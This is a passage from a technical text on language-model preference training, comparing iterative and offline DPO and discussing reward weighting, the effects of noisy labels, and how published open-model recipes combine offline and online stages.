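Four rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.25. With normally distributed rewards, the KL rule given earlier implies that the single round would need about 3,000 candidates per prompt. At β = 1, 64 candidates are ample. Four rounds of 64 each would therefore use 256 candidates per prompt to reach a policy that a single offline pool of 256 can't represent.

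The saving depends on every round succeeding, which isn't guaranteed in real training. The distance from the original model also grows faster than the sum of the individual steps. Each round moves the policy 0.5 nats from its latest reference, but after four rounds it is 8 nats from the first one. The reward model then has to score responses four standard deviations above the original model's, and its training data may contain nothing like them.

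The alternative keeps the original reference policy and changes only the generator. The target then stays where it was, and each candidate from the current policy π_k needs the weight

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The probability ratio in the weight is still unreliable for long responses. But if the policy has reached the target, the policy equals π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z(x), and the weight reduces to Z(x) for every candidate. The normalised weights are then all equal, so unweighted samples from the policy already follow the target distribution. Reward weighting therefore matters most in the first round and gradually becomes unnecessary if training succeeds.

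Experiments with fresh responses fit this pattern, although they don't test the derivation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares rules for choosing pairs in online DPO, using the same prompts, starting model and labelling budget for each, and finds that random selection is hard to beat. In Shi and colleagues' three-round experiment, sampling from the current policy instead of the reference policy raised win rates by more than their improved sampler did.

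#### When new rounds help

Zhang and colleagues found that quality rose in every round when the preference labels were accurate. They then flipped some of the labels at random before training. The table shows average win rates.

| Labels flipped | DPO on existing pairs | DP3O | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
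| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

With 30% of the labels wrong, new rounds of iterative DPO still helped, but DP3O did better than all three rounds combined. With 45% wrong, each round made the policy worse. The reward model had learned little from such noisy data, and iterative DPO used it both to choose the most extreme pair from eight responses and to decide which of the two was better.

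Most of the damage at 45% occurred in round 1, when every response still came from the starting model. Offline training on sampled pools can therefore fail in the same way, and a small β would make the failure worse. The 25 steps in round 1 were enough to move the policy a long way in the wrong direction, so that round's poor result with clean labels can't be due only to a lack of training.

Over Tsai and colleagues' three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose steadily, from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. Their online DPO baseline finished below the model it started from. They tuned only its learning rate and draw no conclusion from the failure, but it does show that sampling from the current policy doesn't guarantee an improvement.

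BRAIn gained much less from new candidates, only half a point under the independent judge. Pandey and colleagues replaced the generator 40 times, but they added each new batch of responses to the old ones, so later updates trained on a mixture. The tasks, models and judges also differed from those of Lanchantin and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain the small gain. The online advantage evidently varies a great deal between setups.

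#### What stops being offline

Regeneration doesn't have to increase the amount of text generated in a single run. Zhang and colleagues divided the prompts among the rounds, so they generated eight responses to each prompt only once. In their tests, iterative DPO took longer than DP3O mainly because DP3O generates no text. An offline method that already samples eight responses to every prompt could adopt the same schedule and generate almost no extra text.

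With several rounds of sampling and training, only the first pool of responses would be reusable across runs. Later responses depend on β, the pairing rule and everything else that shaped the previous policy, so a run with different settings needs its own. Developers can still read and filter the data between rounds, which is impractical in online training, where the generator changes every few steps.

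The reward model also has to stay available. Developers should recheck it in each round, because its accuracy on held-out comparisons between the original model's responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on the new responses. They can repeat the earlier check with a second reward model on each new pool, or ask people to compare some of the pairs.

### Offline and online stages in open recipes

Selecting responses by reward has a long history in published training recipes, though usually without DPO. In rejection sampling, developers generate responses with the current model and fine-tune it on those the reward model ranks highest. Lambert describes this as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and the Llama 2 chat models all relied on it. Llama 2 combined it with PPO, so offline selection and online training have been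 used together since at least 2023.

More recent open recipes often put DPO before online reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, fine-tunes on example answers, then applies DPO to a mixture of its own and other models' responses, and finishes with PPO on problems whose answers a program can check. Olmo 3, from the same institute in 2025, also uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Many of its DPO pairs contrast a strong model's response with a much weaker model's, so they don't depend on the policy's own samples.

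SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in 2025, had no online stage and used a variant of DPO on the same kind of strong-against-weak pairs. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, was trained mainly with GRPO on problems whose answers can be checked. None of these recipes selects its pairs with SNIS weights. Each project also chose its stages for several reasons, so their final scores can't be used to rank the methods.

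The division of labour fits the measurements above. When a program can check the answer, new responses require only computing time and the reward is hard to exploit, so an online stage can run for a long time. A learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from the text the reward model was trained on, which favours a shorter stage with data that people can inspect.

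When training agents, each attempt may require paid searches or slow software. OffSeeker, the web research agent from the discussion of costs, is the clearest case for working offline, since it can be retrained without new searches. However, a pool is most likely to lack a successful attempt on research tasks, because one early mistake can ruin the rest of the attempt. Reweighting the first pool cannot help with tasks that every candidate failed, but a second round of attempts on just those tasks would cost much less than a fully online run.
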